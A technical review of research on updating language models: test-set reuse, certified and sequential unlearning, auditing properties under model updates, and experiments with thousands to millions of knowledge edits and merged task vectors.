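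An exact score reveals more about the test set than a pass or fail result does. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 machine learning textbook, shows that the guarantee for an ordinary test set worsens exponentially with the number of queries when the developer adapts to the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents methods for reusing a test set safely by limiting how much each answer reveals, for example by adding noise. But according to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, the existing methods with guarantees need immense datasets.

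Their simulation shows what can go wrong without a correction. They started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer then proposed 50 changes, continuing in the direction of any change that passed, and tested each one on the same 100 cases with a nominal error rate of 10%. At least one inferior change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. With 50 independent tests at 10%, at least one inferior change would have passed 99.5% of the time. The simulated rate was lower, probably because the proposed models were so similar and because many were clearly worse than the original.

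The simplest correction divides the 10% equally among all the nodes of the tree. It is safe but rejects many good changes. Feng and colleagues recover some of them by passing each approved change's error allowance on to later tests and by accounting for the correlation between the models' results. They also let the developer write an update plan in advance, and they apply a milder correction to versions that stay close to it. In a second simulation, with 15 tests on 800 cases and mostly good changes, the simple correction approved two changes on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while the method with a written plan approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. A trial with intensive-care records produced the same ranking of methods, with smaller differences.

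There is good evidence that reusing a test set does less harm in practice than in the worst case. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that the models with the best scores on the old images also did best on the new ones, and suggests that similarity between models limits the harm from reuse. Two versions of an assistant that differ by one fact edit are even more similar, so overfitting to the test questions may be a modest problem for the company.

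### Why the final weights cannot prove a removal

Proof to an author that a book has been removed from a model must cover the model's history as well as its behaviour. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why the weights cannot provide that proof.

Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes a change to the weights for each one, and applies the average. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. A step that used a particular book might have come out almost the same with other texts. If that holds for every such step, training with the book and training without it can lead to the same weights. A common definition counts data as unlearned if training without it could have produced the model's weights. The original model may already meet that definition,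 so its owner could claim to have unlearned the book without changing anything.

A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without a particular book. The log lists the checkpoints and the batches used between them, and an inspector can rerun each step to check that it leads to the next checkpoint. Because different hardware rounds numbers differently, the inspector has to accept small discrepancies. An owner might use that tolerance to list batches that never contained the book but lead to nearly the same checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In trials on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they matched individual training steps to within 10⁻⁴, and to about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

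Their existence proof assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution, that each step averages over its batch, and that the owner can choose the batch size and draw unlimited further data. Language models are trained on averages over large batches, as the proof assumes, but their examples are not independent, because the pages of a book resemble one another and may differ from everything else in the data. Finding substitutes for a whole book could be much harder than for one handwritten digit, and the trials did not forge a complete training run. Still, the owner has to prove removal, and weights that could have arisen with or without the book don't prove it. The weights can be evidence against the owner, since a model that recites pages of the book has not lost it.

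Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning must be defined by the procedure used, with evidence that the owner ran it. They suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques that let an outsider check that a particular program ran on particular data. The company could at best use this for its own changes, because it downloaded f₀ and has neither the data nor a log from the original training.

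### Certificates for a stream of removals

Certified unlearning starts from a definition of this kind. The removal procedure includes some randomness, so it could produce a range of models, and so could retraining. The certificate requires the two ranges to be nearly indistinguishable. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, no outcome is more than 1.65 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A typical method moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them and then adds random noise to hide the remaining gap. A larger gap or a smaller ε requires more noise.

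Each removal starts from the result of the last, so the gaps can accumulate. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) describes an early method by Guo and colleagues that keeps a running total of the error left by the removals and retrains the model once the total exceeds a limit. If each of the company's removals added a tenth of the limit, the eleventh would force a retraining.

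The total also depends on what the certificate covers. Anyone who saves successive releases can compare them, and certifying each release separately doesn't rule out that the comparison reveals something. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse certificates for each release and for the whole sequence in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. For the same gap, a certificate covering T releases together needs √T times as much noise as one for a single release, or about 3.5 times as much for twelve removals. The owner can compensate by calculating more exactly, which narrows the gap.

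Shang and colleagues use Newton steps, which use the curvature of the loss to move towards its minimum. If the owner keeps an unpublished copy without noise, one step per removal is enough to certify each release, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence. If the owner keeps only the noisy published model between removals, each release needs two steps per removal and the sequence needs three. They prove that this works even when the owner removes a fixed share of all the training data one point at a time, so errors need not grow out of control.

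The proof depends on strong convexity, which means the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards from it in every direction. Each step then moves the model towards the same point and shrinks any error left over from earlier steps. The loss of a large language model has many minima and nearly flat directions, along which such error may never shrink. Two retraining runs may also end with quite different parameters, so the removal procedure has no single target.

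Benarroch and colleagues limit the computation by comparing each removal with a run in which that one person's data was never there but all earlier removals happened as they did. The noise then stays bounded however many requests arrive. They tested the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 100 removals, each covering one writer's images. With 51 correction steps per removal, average accuracy was 87.4%, against 88.4% before any removal, and with five steps it was 81.0%. Full retraining took 200 steps. After the third request in a test of single-record removals, one older method that used a fully retrained model as its reference needed more computation than retraining.

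In exchange, each person gets a separate certificate, and the certificates don't combine into one for all the deleted data. The method also assumes strong convexity. It requires the owner to withdraw each old release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights, and to keep no checkpoints that contain deleted data. The last condition rules out keeping f₀ as a baseline for later audits. If the company saves f₀'s answers instead, it has to make sure they don't reproduce the deleted material.

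The requests must also be independent. Benarroch and colleagues tested this with an artificial user whose data consisted of 16 copies of one mislabelled image. The certificate capped how well an attacker could detect that the user's data had once been present at 0.30 on their scale, and the measured value after a single removal was 0.15. When they split the same data into eight requests and certified each one separately, the measured value rose to 0.91. For an ordinary user, the attack never did much better than chance. Authors who join the same lawsuit do not make independent requests, so a developer would have to certify their removals together.

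### Requests that respond to the model

Most certificates also assume that people don't choose their requests in response to the model's output. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how a guarantee can fail when this assumption is false. The paper examines SISA, a method that splits the training data at random into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. To remove an example, the owner retrains only the model that saw it. If requests don't depend on the output, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining.

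In their counterexample, the dataset contains every example twice and is split at random into three parts, and each model memorises its own part. The models' vote is right only if the two copies of an example landed in different parts, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If people then delete exactly the examples that the system gets right, every remaining example has both copies in one part, and the system gets all of them wrong. A fully retrained system would use a new random split and get about two-thirds of them right. The owner carried out every removal correctly, but the final model still depends on a split that the deleted examples helped to expose. Experiments with neural networks on three image datasets confirmed the failure when the owner published the separate models.

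Deletion requests to a language model usually depend on what the model has produced, since an author is most likely to object after seeing it reproduce their book. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore models a requester who sees the history and picks the next deletion, up to a fixed number. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues more broadly that methods that meet the standard definitions are unreliable whenever requests depend on the trained model.

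Some methods avoid this problem, including those that draw their random noise only after the request arrives, but most of the ones with proofs need a convex loss. For any kind of model, Gupta and colleagues propose adding enough noise to the published predictions to hide the random choices made in training. Each prediction then uses up part of a privacy budget, and the owner must retrain everything when it runs out. By their formula, a total budget of 0.5, a privacy loss of 0.001 per prediction and a δ of one in a million allow about 2,260 predictions between retrainings. A language model makes one prediction per token, so a few pages of text would exhaust the budget. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings, although far less noise was enough to defeat the attack in their experiments.

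### Auditing one property while the owner changes the model

An auditor may have a narrower task than proving a removal, such as making sure that one measurable property survives future updates. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask when this is possible. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the current model's answers and a description of the class of models the owner might switch to, but does not need to know what kind of model is in use now. The main property they study is statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision.

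A model class is weakly auditable if an auditor with a limited sample can estimate the property and find one model in the class that preserves it as closely as the class allows, up to a chosen error and with high probability. Strong auditability requires the auditor to find exactly the set of models that preserve the property, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class. An owner who knows this set can update to any model in it without a new audit of that property.

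Every finite class is both weakly and strongly auditable. Weak auditing requires on the order of (18/ε²) ln(8N/δ) labelled examples, where N is the number of models in the class. Because this grows only with the logarithm of N, the large numbers at the start of the section are less of a problem for sampling. Suppose the auditor wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula gives roughly 136,000 examples for a class containing all million or so subsets of twenty modifications, and roughly 341,000 for a class containing all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which they could be applied. These figures don't include the computation needed to search the class for suitable models.

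For infinite classes, the answer depends on how varied the models' behaviour can be. The standard measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu define a smaller measure, the SP dimension, which counts labellings as different only if they treat the two groups differently. For straight-line classifiers with two features, this way of counting reduces the eight possible labellings of three points to five. A class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. Since the SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, an auditor can check the gap between groups without learning everything about the model.

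They show that a class with infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable. Even for smaller infinite classes, finding the whole prospect class is generally intractable, so they sample models and estimate what share of them preserve the property. They tested this on two small datasets, with a logistic regression as the original model and neural networks or random forests as the possible updates. With 1,000 labelled examples, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other.

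Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. The negative result does not strictly apply to a real language model, which has finitely many weights, but the positive result is of little use. For the finite class of models with eight billion weights and 16 possible values per weight, the same formula requires about 160 trillion labelled examples. The auditor therefore needs a much narrower class, such as a fixed list of modifications, which a company that edits facts as the news arrives can't supply in advance. The theorems also cover yes-or-no decisions on inputs from a stable distribution, but an assistant writes free text, and its users' questions change.

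A model can also preserve one property while changing greatly in other ways. For example, a model that approves everyone and a model that approves no one both have a gap of zero between the groups, so an owner could switch from one to the other, reversing every decision, and stay within the prospect class.

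## Experiments with long sequences of edits and removals

No proof yet applies to a large language model after hundreds of modifications, so researchers make the modifications and test the resulting model. In 2024, these experiments usually broke the model, sometimes after fewer than 20 edits. Newer editing methods have made thousands or even millions of edits to a single model that still gives most of the new answers. There is less evidence on removals, but it suggests that each removal can make the next one more harmful.

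### Gradual and then abrupt forgetting

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* applied ROME to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 facts. No subject appeared twice, so no edit contradicted another. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly lost earlier edits, and neighbouring facts changed increasingly often. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget nearly all its earlier edits. New edits also began to fail, and the model could no longer do simple tasks such as telling a positive film review from a negative one.

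The researchers applied each of the edits that had ruined the model to a fresh copy, and each one ruined its copy too. On average, such an edit moved the weights of the edited layer about 400 times as far as an ordinary one. MEMIT lasted longer than ROME on GPT-J, breaking down at about 1,400 edits, and lost only about a third as many earlier facts. The edit at which it broke down did not ruin a fresh copy, so the breakdown must have come from the accumulation of edits. A developer can therefore screen out ROME's ruinous edits by trying each one on the original model, but would have to test the model with its accumulated edits to detect MEMIT's breakdown.

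*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested general ability more broadly, with questions on world knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. On Llama 2 and Mistral models with seven billion weights, most editing methods preserved the scores for only about 20 edits, though PMET, a relative of MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 single edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, and so did instruction-tuned models under MEMIT. Li and colleagues concluded that editing was suitable only for small-scale updates. At two edits a week, the company with 216 modifications would have made 20 edits within ten weeks.

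### Norm growth and how ENCORE controls it

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, traced part of the damage to the growing norm of the edited matrices. A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It matters because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which ends up as

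h = h₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ mᵢ.

Here h₀ is the input, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer i. The model predicts the next token from this total. A matrix with a larger norm produces a larger mᵢ, so the edited layers make up more of the total. They can then override the other layers, which helps the edits succeed but also obscures what those layers contribute to unrelated tasks.

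In the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, 10,000 edits with MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original size, while AlphaEdit roughly doubled them. One edited layer's share of the combined size of all the outputs rose from about 1% before editing to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%. The ranking fits the limits that Liu and colleagues derived, which allow weights to grow much faster with MEMIT than with AlphaEdit.

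A second problem is that editors keep adjusting the new value after the new answer is already the most probable one. Before editing, Llama 3 gave facts it had already learned an average probability of 49%. After editing with EMMET, a version of ROME that makes edits in batches, the edited facts averaged 99%.

The editor that Gupta and colleagues propose, ENCORE, addresses both problems. It stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the search. It then chooses the new matrix Ŵ to minimise

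λₚ Σ‖Ŵk₀ − W₀k₀‖² + Σ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖² + λₙ‖Ŵ − W₀‖².

The first two terms come from MEMIT and apply to the old keys k₀ and the edited keys kₑ. The third term is new and penalises any change to the matrix, including changes that do not affect the outputs for the sampled old keys.

With ENCORE, both Llama models kept roughly their original average on six tests of general ability through 10,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 88.8% of edits, compared with 49.7% for MEMIT, which is close to chance. Locality was weaker, as the model preferred the edited answer to the correct one on about 40% of questions about neighbouring facts. ENCORE's benefit to the edits varied by model. On GPT-2 XL, its overall editing score was 74.6, compared with 74.2 for MEMIT.

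Anyone who has the original and edited weights can compute norm growth without running test questions, so it is an easy warning sign to check. It can't replace behavioural tests, however, because AlphaEdit only doubled the norms and the edited model still lost general ability.

### Edits in a separate memory

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, beside one feed-forward matrix. Each edit may change only some of the new matrix's columns, 4,096 out of 14,336 in Llama 3. The editor picks the columns based on which internal values are largest for the prompt, so that reworded questions select similar columns. A fixed shuffle then directs the changes away from the columns that most prompts use heavily.

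MEMOIR also stores the column pattern of every edit. For each question, it compares the question's column pattern with the stored ones. If one matches closely enough, it activates that edit's columns. Otherwise, it uses only the original matrix.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, making one edit at a time. The table compares MEMOIR with two other memory-based editors, GRACE and WISE, and with AlphaEdit. GRACE stores corrected internal states and retrieves them only for very similar inputs, while WISE keeps its edits in a separate copy of a layer.

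| Editor | Success, 7,000 edits | Generalization | Locality | Success, 15,000 edits | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE reproduces almost every edit when the prompt keeps the original wording but fails on most rewordings. MEMOIR does well on all three measures, but without its matching step, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68. An auditor of such a system therefore needs the memory matrix and the stored patterns as well as the model, but the developer can undo all the edits by switching the memory off.

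AlphaEdit's scores here differ sharply from those that Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *UltraEdit*, where it reached 74% success on the same model and question set after 20,000 edits. But they applied the edits in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 200 times, compared with 7,000 times in the first MEMOIR test. Other settings may also have differed, but the number of updates probably matters more than the number of facts. A company that edits one fact at a time shouldn't rely on results from batches of 100. Even in batches, AlphaEdit scored 0% on a Mistral model.

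### Two million edits

UltraEdit, the editor that Gu and colleagues introduce, is fast mostly because it skips the search for a new value. It runs the question through the model once and records h, the input to the edited layer. It then computes the gradient v, which describes how a small change in the layer's output would affect the error on the desired answer. After rescaling both with averages from all the edits so far, it calculates the change to the matrix in one step. On Llama 3, Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit for UltraEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit. At those speeds, two million edits would take about 39 hours with UltraEdit and more than four months with AlphaEdit.

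Gu and colleagues made two million edits to each of four models, in batches of 100, using questions they generated from the Wikidata knowledge base. The success rate on Llama 3 was 85.7% after 20,000 edits and 83.5% after two million, and the other three models ended between 80.7% and 81.7%. Scores fell more on WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata, where Llama 3 went from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000.

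### Why early edits can help later ones

UltraEdit and some other durable editors share a step that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalization. In its fullest form, it replaces each gradient v by

ṽ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(v − μ̂),

where μ̂ is a running estimate of the average gradient and Σ̂ summarises how gradients vary around it. UltraEdit uses a simpler version that rescales each entry of the vector separately.

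Subtracting the average removes whatever all the edits have in common. Suppose each gradient consists of two numbers, the first always 10 and the second randomly +1 or −1. If the editor applied 1,000 of them directly, the push in the first direction would add up to 10,000. In the second direction, the pushes would mostly cancel and typically leave about 32. With the average subtracted, only the second part remains. This prevents the steady push in one direction that makes damage grow in proportion to the number of edits. The editor then calculates its change Δ to the matrix by minimising

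‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

The columns of H are the layer inputs for the current batch, and V contains the normalized gradients, scaled and negated so that the error falls. The second term keeps the change small.

A running average based on few edits is inaccurate, so early edits help later ones by improving it. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits succeeded more often when it followed the first half than when it was applied alone. Their editor, StableEdit, uses this effect by making 2,000 warm-up edits. On a Mistral model, the warm-up raised success from 77.0% to 78.9%. When they replaced the warm-up facts with altered medical facts, scores on two general question sets changed by only 0.43 points on average. The benefit therefore seems to come from better statistics rather than related content.

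The proof describes a loop in which better estimates limit the size of updates, smaller updates keep the gradients from changing quickly, and slowly changing gradients are easier to estimate. For unrelated edits, the updates also become perpendicular on average. Measurements fit these predictions. Successive updates were nearly perpendicular on GPT-J, and their size stayed limited on Llama 3, while the size of AlphaEdit's updates kept growing.

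However, the proof needs strong assumptions. Every edit must be drawn independently from the same distribution, which fails when an election changes a whole cabinet at once. The gradients must respond smoothly to weight changes and vary in every direction. Most importantly, changes in the true average and spread must shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of batches. The theorem shows only that updates stay limited, which is not enough to guarantee that these changes shrink that fast.

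Ma and colleagues can't observe the true average, so they show that the running estimate stabilizes. This is weak evidence because each new batch affects a running average only in proportion to its share of all the edits so far. The estimate would therefore stabilize even if the true average kept changing.

Both studies also tested editing without normalization. The edits seem to have had no effect, although both studies report a collapse. StableEdit's success on WikiBigEdit with Mistral fell to 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. UltraEdit's average success over three models fell to 36.15%, exactly their average before editing. Without rescaling, the updates were apparently too small to change the answers. A more informative test kept normalization but froze its statistics, and success fell to 1.1%. A developer who uses such an editor should therefore save the running statistics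 with each checkpoint.

The company's 200 edits would barely test this mechanism. They fill two batches of 100, and StableEdit's warm-up alone takes ten times as many.

### What these tests leave out

General ability after two million edits is unknown, because Gu and colleagues did not evaluate it. They tested general ability, including on MMLU, up to 20,000 edits and found almost no change. Ma and colleagues found similar results on five language tasks up to 30,000 edits. But 30,000 is only 1.5% of two million, and experiments with MEMIT show that a model can work well through many edits before it breaks.

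The locality scores can't fill this gap. The unedited Llama 3 answered 27% of the unrelated Wikidata questions correctly. It answered 69% correctly after 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, and 78% after two million. If the edits had left unrelated behaviour unchanged, the score would have stayed near 27%.

The edits may have taught the model the form of answer the test requires. Results on FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, support this. The unedited Llama 3 scored 0.26% on unrelated claims, far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, so it can't have been answering in the required form. After editing, it scored 67%. These figures show that the model still gives correct answers, but an auditor also needs to know which answers changed.

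An edit that works on the edited question may also fail when the fact is used in other ways. In the 2024 experiments, ROME changed answers to questions in ZsRE, but when the model had to complete a sentence, it didn't give the new answer about 70% of the time. One edit set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, but the model still continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The newer editors may do better, but combining facts remains hard. After about 17,000 edits with StableEdit, a Mistral model gave 79% of the new answers when asked directly. It correctly answered 37% of questions that combine two facts, compared with 30% before editing.

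### Forgetting and failure to learn

Some newer methods fail on some tasks before reaching thousands of edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) edited models that read both text and images, trying to make them recognise objects such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They used two Qwen3-VL models and a Gemma 3 model, with four to twelve billion weights. Single corrections succeeded at least 84% of the time with every method. When the researchers made corrections one after another, performance fell sharply by 50 edits. At 250 edits, the performance of two fine-tuning methods was close to zero on both Qwen models.

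A low final score can mean that the model forgot its early edits or that the edits interfered with one another more generally. To separate these, Nikandrou and colleagues compared success on the oldest and the most recent quarter of the edits in the smaller Qwen model:

| Method | Oldest quarter | Most recent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the link between image and text | 8.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 19.2% | 54.4% |
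| Preference training (DPO) | 16.8% | 56.8% |
| WISE, choosing its memory by text | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| WISE, choosing its memory by image | 29.6% | 31.2% |

The comparison presumably comes from a sequence of fewer than 250 edits, since two of these methods had almost completely failed by the 250th. The first three methods clearly forget, because recent edits survive much more often than old ones. WISE does about equally badly on recent and old edits, so age doesn't explain its failures, which Nikandrou and colleagues attribute to interference among the accumulated edits.

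The comparison can't show whether a recent WISE edit never worked or worked only briefly. Testing each edit immediately after it was made would settle this.

This study doesn't contradict the results from long text sequences, because its sequences did not include ENCORE, MEMOIR or any editor with lifelong normalization. Its task is also harder, since the model has to recognise new photographs of the same kind of object. Still, results from one task may not carry over to another. In the MEMOIR tests, WISE achieved 66% success after 1,000 text edits to Llama 3, more than twice its success in this study.

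### Rebuilding from the original model

The company can avoid a long sequence of edits by keeping f₀ and a list of the requests still in force, then applying all of them to f₀ in one batch whenever the list changes. Gupta and colleagues report 8.7 seconds per edit for MEMIT on Llama 3 and about 3.4 seconds for ENCORE, so 200 edits would take about 29 minutes with MEMIT or 11 minutes with ENCORE. When a request is withdrawn, the company can remove it from the list and doesn't need to reverse the edit, because the next batch starts from f₀.

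Liu and colleagues found that batch editing of a Llama 3 model still worked at 10,000 edits, so 200 should pose little difficulty. The engineers would have to repeat all their tests after each rebuild, because solving for all the edits together can change unrelated facts in new ways. They would also have to reapply the other modifications, which is hardest for removals.

### Cascading degradation

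In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) study removal requests that arrive over time. Their example is a blog site whose users close their accounts and ask it to delete their posts from its language model. They distinguish two ways the damage grows.

The first is accumulative decline, in which every removal reduces the model's general ability and the losses add up. If each removal lowered the remaining ability by 3%, the model would keep 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its original ability after 20 removals, although each step might pass a test that allows a 5% loss. The company's 12 removals would leave 69%. To keep 95% after 20 removals, each could lower the remaining ability by no more than about 0.26%.

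The second is cascading degradation. Removing one user's posts also partly erases similar posts by other users. If one of those users later asks for deletion, the developer applies a full-strength removal to material that is already partly erased, which does extra damage, so each removal can do more harm than the last. If the first reduces the model's ability by 3% and every loss is a tenth larger than the one before, only 16% of the original ability remains after 20 removals. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows how much the total damage depends on whether the loss per removal stays constant.

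Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested for this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which they split into five parts and removed one at a time. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent, together with training on material to keep. Before each removal, they measured the probability the model assigned to the answers about to be removed. Earlier removals had already lowered these probabilities substantially.

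They then compared one-by-one removal with independent removal, in which each of the five removals started from the original model. They matched the two methods on how much the model's answers still overlapped with the text it was supposed to forget. One-by-one removal still reduced the model's general ability more per step, and the gap widened as the sequence went on.

This is good evidence that the sequence itself does harm, but it doesn't show why. Removing half-forgotten material too forcefully would explain the result, because the probability the model assigns to a text can keep falling after the text stops appearing in its answers. Damage from earlier removals may also make the model more fragile.

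### Why half-forgotten material suffers more

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. For a simple yes-or-no classifier that gives the correct answer probability p, each step lowers the answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If an earlier removal has lowered p from 0.95 to 0.5, then 1 − p has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, so the next step is ten times as large, although less remains to remove.

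Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for two related datasets. They compare the weight change from removing the second dataset after the first with the change from removing it alone:

‖Δθ after the first‖ > ‖Δθ alone‖ + TC√n.

T is the number of steps, n is the number of examples in each dataset, and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. The change is measured by its effect on the model's outputs for the data. The proof covers a simple classifier and a fixed number of steps, so a developer who stops early could avoid some of the harm.

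The two-key store from the theory section shows why a target matters. Let W start at (1, 0.5), so that the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) both return 1, and let removal mean bringing a key's value to 0. Removing k₁ changes W to (0, 0.5), which also lowers the value of k₂ to 0.4. To remove k₂ next, a method with a target lowers its value by only 0.4, and W ends at (−0.24, 0.18). With a method that always lowers the value by 1, the right amount for the original model, W ends at (−0.6, −0.3). An unrelated fact with the key (0, 1) should have stayed at 0.5, but it ends at 0.18 with the target and at −0.3 without it.

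### Adapting the strength of each removal

The method that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose, ALKN, fine-tunes the current model on the material to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting task vector. Ordinary fine-tuning would push hardest on text that the model finds improbable, which includes half-forgotten text. ALKN therefore weights each token by

ỹ = σ(s(π − 1)),

where π is the probability that the model gave the token before fine-tuning, s is a positive scaling factor and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 for a token that the model predicts with certainty and falls as the token becomes less probable, so half-forgotten text produces a smaller task vector.

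ALKN also limits which weights each removal changes. It learns a mask that steers different removals towards different weights, and it lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier removals relied on. In experiments on three datasets, models kept more than 95% of their general ability with ALKN but lost all of it with some older methods. The researchers measured this ability with a test built from material that the models had probably seen in training, because a loss is easiest to detect on material the model had already learned.

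### Revival and joint removal

A later removal might also restore what an earlier one removed. Overlap alone seems unlikely to cause this if the requests are similar, because both removals push in the same direction. In the two-key example, the value for k₁ was 0 after its own removal and fell to −0.24 or −0.6 after the next one. The greater risk comes from training the model on material it should keep, which is part of many removals. If this material resembles a book that the developer removed earlier, the training could make the book's text more probable again, especially if the earlier removal only suppressed it.

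The TOFU comparison measured how earlier removals affected later ones. To check for revival across its 12 removals, the company would have to retest every earlier removal after each new one, for a total of 66 repeat tests.

Redoing all the removals together from the original model would avoid starting from a model already altered by earlier removals. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also compare joint with one-by-one removal and treat the result as further evidence of cascading degradation. But if the company redid the whole set with every request, 12 requests would require 78 removals instead of 12. It could reduce this work by waiting to handle several requests at once, but Article 17 of the GDPR requires it to erase personal data without undue delay.

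Joint removal also requires the company to keep the original model and every text someone asked it to delete. A sealed archive of those texts may be acceptable in a copyright dispute, but keeping personal data may violate the request the removal is meant to satisfy. Wuerkaixi and colleagues assume that the developer no longer has the data from other removals, which leaves one-by-one removal as the only choice.

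## Experiments with added, subtracted and merged task vectors

Merging applies several changes at once instead of one after another. Each specialist model starts from the same base, so no change builds on weights that earlier changes have damaged. But the developer trains the specialists separately and finds out only after the merge whether they work together.

### From two vectors to eight

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight classification tasks and merged them by adding their task vectors. For each task, they divided the merged model's accuracy by that of the model fine-tuned on the task. Models merged from two task vectors kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered accuracy on that task from an average of 64.8% to 19.0%,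 while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Subtraction was less reliable in a larger language model. The original toxicity experiment used GPT-2 Large, but in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain subtraction failed to make a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights much less toxic without harming its other abilities. The paper attributes this to changes in the toxicity vector that are shared with other fine-tuned models. The researchers compared the vector with those from seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and subtracted only the part unique to toxicity. This reduced toxic output and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

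The image results also depended on training all eight specialists with the same recipe. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) varied the recipe for a small CLIP model. Under the usual conditions, adding eight vectors kept an average of 78.0% of the specialists' accuracy. When one specialist was trained with ten times the learning rate, its vector became five to seven times as long, and the average fell to 71.8%. If two vectors are perpendicular and one is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the long one and 0.16 with the short one, so the merged model mostly follows the long one.

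Low confidence did more harm. With label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a model from being fully certain, the specialists were as accurate as before, but the merged model kept only 58.3% of their accuracy. Its accuracy was 51.0%, hardly better than the 47.3% of the model without fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues repaired most of the damage by shortening overlong vectors and briefly retraining the specialists to be more confident. A company that downloads adapters from several suppliers can't expect them to have been trained the same way, so it should at least compare the vectors' lengths before merging.

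### A grid of merged models

Accuracy shows how well a merged model does a task. Zhu and colleagues measured how far its output departs from what the separate changes would predict. They used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 0.5 to eight billion weights and trained LoRA adapters for tasks such as mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses. They trained each adapter three times with different random seeds. For each pair of task vectors they built a grid of models,

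θ(α, β) = θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B,

with α and β each taking seven values from 0 to 1.2. The point (1, 1) is the ordinary merge, and the two edges of the grid where α or β is 0 contain only one of the vectors.

At each point, they recorded the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Applied to these logits, the additive prediction from the theory section is

ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).

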